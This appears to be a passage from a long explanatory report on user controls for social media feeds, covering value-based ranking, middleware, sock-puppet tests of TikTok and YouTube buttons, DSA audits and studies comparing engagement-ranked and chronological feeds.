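An extension's main weakness is that it can only work with posts the platform has already chosen. In the invented feed, it could move the gardening notice from last place to first, but it couldn't find the videos about roses and beans. Extensions also can't normally change what a phone app shows. The reordering happens on the user's device, but the scoring may happen elsewhere. If the extension sends posts to a company's language model, that company sees much of what is in the user's feed.

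### Ranking by values

The most detailed test of this approach is in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), which describes two experiments with X users in 2025. Some of the same researchers had found that X's algorithm tends to amplify posts that clash with users' values. The experiments let people rank posts by those values directly.

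The researchers used Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post's text, images and links and scored it from 0 to 6 on every value, with 0 meaning that the post didn't express the value or contradicted it. To check the scores, they used 4,562 posts that at least four people had each rated. The model's scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating. That is a fairly large error on a scale of 0 to 6, but a typical person's ratings were 1.07 points from the average of the others.

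Users set a slider for each value between −1 and 1. The system multiplied each slider by the post's score for that value and added up the results:

score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

Suppose the user in the invented example sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, and leaves everything else at zero. With made-up value scores, the six posts would come out like this:

| Post | Caring | Power | Total |
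|---|---|---|---|
| A: Friend's photo | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| F: Gardening club notice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C: Fitness video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: Politics from a news page | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E: Cooking video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: Political quarrel | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The quarrel falls from first place to last. C, B and E tie, so they keep the order that the platform gave them.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed an extension that collected posts from their own For You feeds. In each of four trials, they then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One used X's order and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed was which in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 37% got all four trials right, compared with 6% expected by chance.

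Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants identified the feed ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but the one ranked by independent actions only 62.0% of the time. For respect, which the theory defines as avoiding upsetting other people, the figure was 47.1%, no better than guessing. This makes sense, since it is hard to notice when a post avoids upsetting anyone.

The second experiment had 250 participants, who set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. Overall, participants recognised their feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The researchers compared one slider with several only after looking at the results, so this comparison is less certain than the overall figure. Beyond the first slider, adding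 more made little difference.

Random guesses are right half the time, so these percentages overstate how often people recognised their feed. If people guessed at random when they couldn't tell the feeds apart, a score of 61.5% means they recognised their feed in only about 23% of trials, compared with 45% for one slider. A product with 19 sliders would therefore leave many users unsure whether the sliders did anything, even though the order had changed almost completely. Among the 47 people who could use all 19, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

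Participants could also recognise a feed without preferring it, and they used the system for only one session. The study is evidence that a language model can turn abstract values into a noticeably different feed, but weaker evidence that people would want to read that feed every day. The practical lesson for builders is to start with one or two values and show examples of posts that each value would raise or lower.

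### Laws that would let outsiders in

None of the feed laws covered earlier requires a platform to accept a ranking made by an outsider. Dina calls the EU's rule on non-profiled feeds a "thin version" of what Graze offers. That description is fair, because the platform designs both the default feed and the alternative.

Utah has gone a bit further with its Digital Choice Act, which the governor signed in March 2025, according to Harvard's Ash Center. Utah Code's *Data interoperability requirements* (2026) requires social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share a common set of their personal data with other services they choose. The definitions in Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026 and are due to change a year later, include the user's network of connections in that data.

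This could help someone take their list of friends to a rival app with a better ranking, but it would not let that rival rank the posts inside Instagram. A law that required Instagram to allow this would have to specify which posts the platform must supply, how quickly the outside service must return its ranking, and who is responsible when a feed causes harm.

### The case for outside rankings and the objections

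Supporters of middleware make two main arguments. The first is that competition gives a platform a reason to improve its own ranking, because readers can switch to another. For example, For You, which one person runs on a gaming PC, now competes with Discover, Bluesky's official recommendation feed. The second is that people have different values and no single company can serve them all. A civil rights group, a fact-checking organisation and a family charity could each offer its own version of the same network. In The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022), the journalist Julia Angwin wanted to replace YouTube's recommendations for a 14-year-old son with a list chosen by a maths channel he liked.

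Privacy is the most serious objection. Every extra operator is another place where data can leak, and users are unlikely to check how a hobbyist stores it. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving operators combined figures, such as how many readers clicked a post or scrolled past it, without showing who did what. That would be enough for most topic feeds, but not for For You, which can't recommend anything without identifying the user.

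**Cost** seems less of a problem than people feared, at least on a small network. Spacecowboy estimates that the same PC could serve about 2.1 million people a day, more than are active on Bluesky, with a version of the algorithm that needs less computation. But Instagram and TikTok are much larger. A feed that depends on one unpaid person can also disappear when that person loses interest.

On **moderation**, the platform can keep the final check, as Bluesky does. This works for posts that break a rule, but not for a feed that leaves out one side of an argument, because every post in that feed is acceptable. Platforms can skew their own rankings in the same way, but regulators can find a platform more easily than the maker of a feed.

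**Low use** is partly due to poor publicity. Feed creators complained to Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know custom feeds exist, and one said the app had been promoting the same top feeds, all in English, for two years. Low use also matters less than the median of three likes suggests, since a feed for a small birdwatching club can succeed with three readers. A related worry is that most people will find it too complicated to choose between algorithms. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Angwin that presets such as "news junkie" or "friends and family" would solve this, as they do on televisions.

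Finally, critics worry about **fragmentation**, with everybody retreating into a feed that agrees with them. Giansiracusa answered that neighbours with different politics would still be on the same platform and see each other's posts, with different emphasis. Personalised default feeds already differ from person to person, so middleware wouldn't end a shared experience. But Giansiracusa also admitted not knowing what would happen on a global scale, and nobody seems to have tested it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can reduce a value they dislike, which would help with fragmentation but remove some of the control that the sliders give.

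### What would work on a closed video app

Bluesky is mostly text, and anyone can read its public stream. TikTok and Instagram are built around video and don't give outsiders similar access. The lack of access matters much more than the video format. Spacecowboy also runs a video version of For You, which suggests that a feed can recommend videos well if it has data on who liked what.

| Part of the design | On Bluesky | On a closed video app |
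|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | The feed's server reads everything | The platform has to supply candidates |
| Evidence of people's tastes | Public likes | Mostly viewing time, which only the platform can see |
| Labels for topics or values | The operator can label the text itself | The platform would have to share its labels, or the operator would need speech and images from every video |
| Scoring | Any rule the operator likes | The same |
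| Display | The app fetches the posts on the list | The same, but the app has to load the next few videos in advance |

The lower half of the table is encouraging because a list of identifiers works as well for videos as for text, and a weighted sum of values or topics needs no change once the videos have been labelled.

A closed platform could fetch the candidate items itself, remove any that are ineligible and pass the rest, with their labels, to the outside ranker. It could also run the ranker's code on its own servers, so that no viewing data leaves the company. Compass, a research system that Zhou and colleagues describe, divides the work in a similar way. The platform does the large-scale personalisation, and users add their own changes on top.

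The platform should let the ranker request candidate posts by topic, author or date, and should send them before the platform's light model cuts the list to 100. This would avoid the main weakness of browser extensions.

The app also needs something to show when the outside service fails. For You, which is run from a living room, was available 99.77% of the time in the first months of 2026, which left users without a feed for about 23 minutes a week. During an outage, the app should show the last list it received or recent posts from followed accounts. Going back to the default feed would undo the user's choice, which the Dutch court told Meta to stop doing.

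## Testing whether the controls work

A control can accept every request and still leave the feed almost unchanged. Users can't easily tell, because feeds change from day to day. Comparing accounts that use the control with similar accounts that don't shows whether it changes the feed.

Researchers have tested a few buttons on TikTok and YouTube. Their results vary a lot. For one YouTube button, published estimates of the share of unwanted recommendations it removes are 11% and 88%. There seems to be no comparable public test of TikTok's topic sliders, Instagram's Your Algorithm or Facebook's written requests.

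### A test procedure

Suppose a platform offers a setting called "No dieting posts". A tester could take these steps:

1. Define the promised effect. A test can confirm or refute "no dieting posts among your recommendations from tomorrow", but not "better recommendations".
2. Create at least ten pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair need the same country, settings and viewing history, and both must have watched enough dieting videos for some to appear in their feeds.
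3. Establish a baseline by recording the next 40 posts on every account, leaving out ads. The person who labels the posts shouldn't know which account they came from.
4. Toss a coin to pick one account in each pair, and apply one control to it. Check that the platform has saved the setting.
5. Leave the other account untouched, but use it at the same times and in the same way.
6. Measure the share of dieting posts again, in several blocks of 40. The time to effect is how long the share takes to fall to half that of the untouched account and stay there. Record it in hours and in posts viewed.
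7. Check for a relapse after a day, a week and a month, and look in other sections of the app. Then watch a few dieting videos on both accounts to see whether the request survives.
8. Count the posts that the control removed by mistake.

The last step is hard for outsiders because they can't see the removed posts, but they can make a rough estimate using the untouched accounts. If cooking makes up 15% of those accounts' feeds but only 10% of the feeds with the dieting filter, the filter is probably removing about a third of the cooking posts as well.

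Measuring a feed also changes it. Every video a test account watches or skips gives the recommender system new data, so all the test accounts should follow the same rule about what to watch.

### What a fall from 40 posts to 20 can show

Suppose ten accounts use the control. Beforehand, 40 of the 400 posts in their combined feeds are about dieting, and afterwards 20 of 400 are. The share has fallen by 5 percentage points, from 10% to 5%.

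Some of that drop could be luck. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0185, or 1.85 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests. Here the interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points, so the control seems to work, but its effect could be anywhere from tiny to large.

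But this calculation assumes that the 800 posts are independent, as if each had been drawn at random from a different feed. Posts from one account all depend on the same profile, and a system that has classified someone as interested in dieting videos may show them eight in a row. Even 4,000 posts from a single account would reveal very little about how the control works for anyone else.

It is safer to calculate the change for each account and then measure how much those changes vary. Suppose the number of dieting posts falls by 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 on six accounts, stays the same on three and rises by 1 on the last. The average drop is still 2 posts out of 40, or 5 percentage points. But the 95% interval now runs from just below zero to about 10 points, because most of the drop comes from three accounts. The tester can no longer rule out that the control has no effect. Adding accounts would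 narrow the interval much more than collecting more posts from the same ten.

The untouched accounts matter just as much. If their dieting posts fall from 40 to 30 in the same week, perhaps because a trend has ended, only 2.5 of the 5 points can be attributed to the control. Subtracting one uncertain change from another also adds uncertainty, so even if every post were independent, the interval for the remaining effect would be about −2.8 to 7.8 points.

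Another reason tests with real users need a comparison group is that people tend to use the controls when their feed is unusually bad, and an unusually bad feed will often improve on its own.

### TikTok's "Not interested" button

The best recent test of a feed control is *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, which a team at Northeastern University published in May 2026. It compared two ways of rejecting a topic on TikTok's mobile app. Some accounts skipped every video on the topic within two seconds, while others watched the videos and then pressed "Not interested", which TikTok hides in the Share menu or behind a long press.

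The researchers ran the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, using new accounts on simulated Android phones. Each of the 15 runs had three stages of 200 videos:

- **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through For You, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest.
- **Rejecting it.** Four copies of that account began rejecting the topic, two by skipping and two with the button.
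- **Returning to it.** One account from each pair started watching the topic again, while the other continued to reject it.

TikTok's recommendations adapted quickly. In the first stage, cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed and fitness reached 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and sports betting and fitness made up 1.5% each.

The copies provide a fair comparison. To make them, the researchers recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while the original account was being used to watch videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, four copies and their original had similar shares of cooking in their next 200 recommendations, all well above those of three fresh accounts. The check didn't disturb the feeds because the researchers had found a way to fetch recommendations without telling TikTok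 whether anyone had watched them.

A smaller experiment on cooking measured how much each method reduced the topic. It used two accounts for each response, and so 400 videos:

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction compared with watching |
|---|---|---|
| Continued watching | 30.5% | |
| Skipped them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The button reduced cooking content to a level that the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish from that of an unpersonalised feed. Each figure comes from only two accounts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

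The 15 main runs were less consistent. The table shows how often the researchers found a statistically significant difference. A "relapse" means that an account that resumed watching the topic got more of it than the account still rejecting it.

| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
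| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button therefore seems to protect better against a relapse, though 15 runs are too few to be sure. TikTok's relapse was also partly reasonable, since an account that starts watching cooking videos again gives the system a reason to recommend them. A relapse is more serious for sports betting, where watching a few videos in a weak moment shouldn't cancel a request that someone made for good reasons.

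To compare the button with skipping, the researchers combined 400 videos from two accounts and treated them as independent, which is the weakness described earlier. They used a stricter threshold than usual, 99% confidence instead of 95%, but some of the individual "significant" results may still reflect differences between accounts. The pattern across all 15 runs is therefore more convincing than any single run.

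Only the study's small cooking experiment included accounts that continued watching, so the 84.4% reduction may not apply to fitness or betting. The test accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, had only one interest, and rejected it more persistently than most people would. They also didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one, as a real user might.

A language model labelled the videos from captions, hashtags and other text. It agreed with the majority label from four human labellers about 94% to 96% of the time but missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true cooking shares were probably higher. The study measured relapse over 200 videos, so it can't show whether a rejected topic returns after several weeks.

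The researchers don't claim that real users would get the same results. They point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint the person who presses it. Someone who wants no betting videos at all may reasonably consider even 5% a failure.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Two 2022 studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about a similar button. YouTube may have changed its system since then, so the studies are now mainly useful as lessons in how to run a test.

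Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the larger study, *Does this button work?*, using data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined whether the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In one group the button sent nothing, like a placebo in a medical trial. The placebo group is a better comparison than people who never press anything, because everyone in it had also seen a video they wanted to reject.

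Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the user had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos from one of four political or anti-religious categories, then performed one action 40 times to get rid of them. "Not interested" came out best:

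| Action | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average change in the topic's share of the home page |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | −88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | −49% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% for videos already watched, −30% for recommended ones |
| Nothing | Comparison group | +32% |

The two columns measure different things, but that can't fully explain why "Not interested" comes last in one and first in the other. Differences in how the buttons were used probably matter more. The automated accounts did nothing but reject one topic repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video on any subject and then watch something similar. Liu and colleagues make much the same point about the differences between the studies.

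Both results could therefore be right. "Not interested" could clear a topic from the home page if someone used it relentlessly, but it did little for ordinary users. Mozilla's figure better reflects what most people experienced.

The automated test was also fairly small. It recorded the top ten recommendations from five accounts for each combination of topic and action, so a fall from 42% to 2% meant going from 21 videos to one. The 32% increase on the untouched accounts wasn't statistically significant, but it still shows why they were worth including. Without them, an action that only stopped the topic from growing would have looked useless.

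None of the actions significantly affected the recommendations beside a playing video, which seem to depend mostly on the video itself. A tester who checked only the home page would have concluded that "Not interested" had solved the problem.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's report in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, saying that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints". This is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure. "Don't recommend channel" is only meant to remove a channel, and it did that well in the automated test, where at most 2% of the final recommendations came from channels the account had rejected. But YouTube's defence is weaker for "Not interested", because users can't tell from the name how much to expect it to remove.

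People also need to know that a control exists. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of US adults who used YouTube didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Making a button easier to see helps, since Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject videos when Mozilla gave them a prominent button.

### How quickly findings expire

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits, which use researcher-run accounts to observe a recommender system. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier study's code was no longer available, and another's lacked essential parts. During the new study, TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times and banned five of the accounts before they had finished. It banned 15 more afterwards.

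Earlier audits had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 viewing time did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar, measured by hashtags, compared with 35% in a study that used data from more than three years earlier.

Some of the difference may come from the tests rather than from a change to TikTok's algorithm. In one older study, the accounts sometimes watched videos on their chosen topic for less time than other videos, which could have hidden the effect of viewing time. In the new study, Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, and most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may never have registered those actions, in which case the study couldn't measure their effect.

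The test procedure includes a check that the platform has saved the setting. Without that check, a tester could report that a control has no effect when the platform never received the request.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. By a strict comparison of hashtags, the feeds of US accounts were 25% to 38% similar to each other, while most accounts in other countries had feeds about a tenth as similar. A looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, gave 80% to 90% for the US accounts and about 65% for most of the others. Location looks decisive by the strict measure but moderately important by the looser one. Testers should choose their measure before they see the results and publish the individual counts so that others can try other measures.

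The result of a single test can go out of date. X changed the weight it gives to "not interested" between August and December 2026, so even a perfect test from that summer might not describe the feed in winter. A regulator that wants to know whether a control still works needs to repeat the same test regularly, perhaps every month, with code that other people can run.

Better automated accounts should make these tests cheaper. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models to run 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each account had a description of a fictional person, which the model used to choose what to like, follow or ignore. The researchers could change the age, gender or location given to X while keeping the account's behaviour the same.

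Averaged over all the fictional people, these changes had almost no effect, but they affected some individuals substantially and in different directions. A feed control could likewise work well for one group and badly for another while its average result looks acceptable. Language models also have built-in assumptions about how people behave, so tests like this should supplement studies of real users.

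### What official auditors checked

The DSA requires very large platforms to have an independent audit every year, which should in theory settle whether their feed controls work. But Solarova and colleagues reviewed four reports from the first round, in late 2024, and found that the auditors had checked quite different things.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported about users' ranking options |
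|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The options were available at any time and easy to reach |
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations changed after the auditor altered the options |
| TikTok | KPMG | It couldn't establish that the options had worked throughout the period |

Meta's auditors inspected the apps and confirmed that users could select and change their preferred ranking. According to the published reports, the auditors didn't measure what happened to the feed afterwards. The reports on Facebook and Instagram are also nearly identical, although the two apps are quite different.

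Even the auditors' conclusion about access looks generous, because the judge in the Bits of Freedom case later found the same choice too hard to reach on several of Meta's screens. The ruling concerned later versions of the apps, so it doesn't strictly contradict the audit, but it suggests that the auditors applied a less demanding standard of "easily accessible" than the judge did.

YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change in the settings, which showed that the options had some effect. But the public report doesn't give the size of that effect. Feeds also change between visits even when the settings don't, so a before-and-after comparison needs a second account whose settings stay the same.

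TikTok's auditors set out to determine whether the options had altered the ranking properly throughout the audit period. TikTok was continually retraining and modifying its recommender systems, and the auditors said they "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes". An auditor can try a setting on the day of the inspection, but to know whether it worked six months earlier, they need test results from the version running then, or a way to run that version again.

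TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion after admitting that they couldn't confirm a real effect, while YouTube's and Meta's auditors reached positive ones on thinner evidence. This creates a bad incentive, because an auditor who looks for a real effect and can't confirm it produces a worse-looking report than one who only checks that a button exists.

Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X changed auditor after its first, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, while the other platforms kept theirs. X may have had other reasons, but the change could still discourage auditors who want to be rehired from writing critical reports.

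KPMG (2026) calculates that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round of audits, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures seem to refer to individual obligations, because KPMG also reports that 19 of the 21 very large platforms still received a negative overall opinion. The higher pass rate isn't evidence that feed controls have become more effective unless the auditors have started measuring the controls' effects.

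### Checking what a switch does

A screenshot can confirm that a switch exists, but confirming what it does requires evidence about the feed that the user would otherwise have seen. Solarova and colleagues therefore recommend adding sock-puppet tests to conventional audits. Conventional audits would still be needed for matters such as security and staff procedures, which sock-puppet tests can't cover.

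In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, pairing a minor with an adult who had the same interests. TikTok appeared to obey the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it still matched other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, to the minors' interests. The legal definition of an advertisement doesn't cover those videos, so an audit that checked only the advertising system would have missed them.

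Test accounts still can't see what a filter removed or why. The platform could supply most of the missing evidence:

| Question | What an outsider can observe | What the platform could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control change the ranking? | Average differences between groups of accounts | Two rankings for the same visit, one with the control and one without |
| Does it remove the wrong posts? | Changes in the share of related topics | A random sample of removed posts, with their labels and scores |
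| Did it work all year? | Results on the days of the test | Daily test results and a dated record of changes to the system |
| Does it work for everyone? | Results for a limited set of invented users | Results by country, language and age group, including how often the setting failed to load |
| Does the non-profiled feed ignore the profile? | Whether accounts with different histories get the same feed | A record of which personal data each ranking model used |

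The most useful evidence would be a pair of rankings, one with the user's control applied and one without. A platform can rank the same candidate posts twice for the same user at the same moment and show only the version the user asked for. Because nothing else differs, the control must have caused any difference between the two lists. The comparison should begin when the system fetches candidates, because a request to add a topic may fail before the final ranking.

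This method measures only the immediate effect. Over several weeks, a user who sees fewer political posts will also react to fewer of them, and the system will learn from that. Measuring this longer effect requires comparing groups of accounts that use the control at different times. The platform could randomly assign volunteers to get a new control now or a month later, so nobody would lose an existing one.

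Most of these data concern real people, so the platform shouldn't simply publish them. Auditors could work on the platform's computers and take away only totals, and the samples of removed posts could leave out who would have seen them. Platforms could register researchers' test accounts so that security systems don't ban them. But a platform could easily treat registered accounts differently, so auditors should keep some unregistered ones and check that both kinds get similar results.

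The EU has adopted rules on giving approved researchers access to platform data, according to Compact's review of the DSA's development in 2025. The rules will help with records that platforms already keep. But a platform can't share a record of what the feed would look like without the control if it has never calculated this, so engineers should build the comparison into the control before release.

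## What user control costs and gains compared with the engagement-driven default

A control can work as promised and still give people a worse feed or cause the platform greater losses than it will accept. The natural comparison is with the default feed, which most people use. The best-known experiments compare that feed with a chronological one, so there is better evidence about switching recommendations off than about topic controls or written requests.

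### Why platforms prefer the default

Most large platforms depend on advertising income. Cheng and colleagues explain that this income depends on how much attention users give the platform, such as time on the site and number of visits, and on how precisely the platform can match ads to users. An engagement-driven feed helps with both, because people stay longer and see more ads, and everything they watch or skip gives the platform more data for choosing ads and training its recommender system.

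When someone switches recommendations off, the platform can therefore lose both time to show them ads and data about them. Suppose a user who spent an hour a day in the app now spends 45 minutes. The platform has a quarter less time to show that person ads. If it also follows the European privacy regulators' draft guidelines, it adds nothing from the remaining 45 minutes to the profile it uses for recommendations. Cheng and colleagues think a design change is unlikely to last if it reduces ad views too much, even if it improves the platform in other ways.

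Platforms can also defend the default feed on grounds other than income, because people spend more time with it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter found this in its own experiments. A company could reasonably conclude that it is giving people what they want. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers for similar reasons, since what people say may not predict what they do and may partly reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear.

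### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions that conclusion with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host assumes the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Even a well-meaning host can't tell what the guest wants from how much the guest has eaten.

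Their model of a social media user has two parts. "System 1" reacts impulsively to the post on the screen, while "system 2" thinks ahead. A visit goes like this:

1. System 2 opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worth more than doing something else.
2. Each post has some value to system 2 until the user has had enough. There is a fixed chance of reaching that point after each post, and later posts have no value.
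3. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically, even after having had enough.
4. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wanted post is worth 1.5 points on average and that the time spent on any post would be worth 1 point elsewhere. Each wanted post then gives a net gain of 0.5 points, and each unwanted post a net loss of 1 point. If p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, the user sees an average of p / (1 − p) unwanted posts per visit.

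| Feed | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds produce the same engagement, so a platform that only counts views can't tell them apart, although the user gets seven times as much value from one as from the other. With the last feed, system 2 expects a loss, so the user never opens the app. As p rises, engagement climbs to almost 15 posts per visit and then suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the most active users.

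The model assumes the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even without advertising. Subscriptions or donations would reduce the pressure to sell attention, but a subscription service that judged its feed by viewing time could still keep showing people things they watch but later wish they hadn't.

A more debatable assumption is that system 2's wishes are the real ones. Someone might say in a survey that they want science videos and then enjoy an hour of celebrity gossip, and it isn't obvious that this enjoyment should be ignored. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that all impulsive viewing is harmful. They want platforms to learn which content resembles crisps and which resembles salad, and they argue that even a small amount of additional data can help. Surveys are an obvious source of that data.

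### Three studies of the chronological feed

In the largest of the three studies, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram around the 2020 US election. Both apps have changed a lot since then, so the study's numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

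Milli and colleagues studied Twitter in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each participant, and also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

That summer, after Twitter had become X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological tab (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants had been using the algorithmic tab beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. X wasn't involved in the study.

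| | Facebook and Instagram | Twitter | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the US | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 806 | 4,965 |
| Length | Three months | A snapshot of each feed | About seven weeks |
| Main strength | Meta could measure what people did | People judged individual posts | It tested the switch in both directions |
| Main weakness | Meta changed the default feed during the study | Nobody used the alternative feeds | Most data on use came from the participants' own reports |

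The Facebook and Instagram sample sizes come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

### Time spent

On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed substantially reduced time spent and activity such as liking posts. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that over the whole study, use of TikTok rose by 36% (2.19 hours) and use of YouTube by 20% (5.63 hours, or about 26 minutes a week). This gives some support to Meta's complaint that restrictions on one company send people to another. It also means that a user who leaves a personalised feed may just spend more time in a different one.

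The effects on X were smaller. Among people who had been using the chronological tab, 82.1% of those who switched to the algorithm said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, the figures were 78.9% for those who switched to the chronological tab and 80.5% for those who stayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned tab, which probably made the effects look smaller than they were.

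An experiment on some users can't fully show what would happen if everyone switched. People with a chronological feed still see what their friends share, and those friends may have found it through the default feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation to estimate the effect of giving everyone a chronological feed. On average, each user made 1.5 fewer retweets, but engagement rose in about a third of the months studied. A platform that tried an off switch for only one month could easily misjudge its effect on engagement.

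### Satisfaction

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each post in the study, whether they wanted to see others like it. Posts from the engagement feed scored slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen post from the engagement feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political posts, the engagement feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological one. Overall, the engagement feed also made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, and a little happier.

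The default feed held people's attention but wasn't much better at showing them what they said they wanted. The chronological feed wasn't better at this either, except for politics, so this evidence doesn't support critics who treat it as the feed people would really choose.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them, then picked the ten highest-scoring posts from the pool of about twenty. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they made people happier. Of the alternatives in these studies, this feed is the closest to a topic control or a written request, because it starts from what people say they want. But nobody used it for even an hour, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have kept it.

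On X, neither switch had a significant effect on people's life satisfaction. That measure is a blunt way to evaluate a feed, since someone could find their feed much improved and feel the same about life in general.

### The quality of what people see

In the 2020 trial, the chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more untrustworthy content, according to Kelly in *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*. On Facebook, however, uncivil content fell by almost half. Whether the switch improved the feed depends on which of these kinds of content a person minds most.

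The 68.8% figure needs a large correction because the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's default feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the default feed around the election to limit misinformation. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during that period.

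A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The default feed had about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the temporary changes had cut the default feed's number by 24%, it would normally have had about 78, and the chronological feed would have contained only 29% more. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the temporary changes didn't cover the whole trial and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

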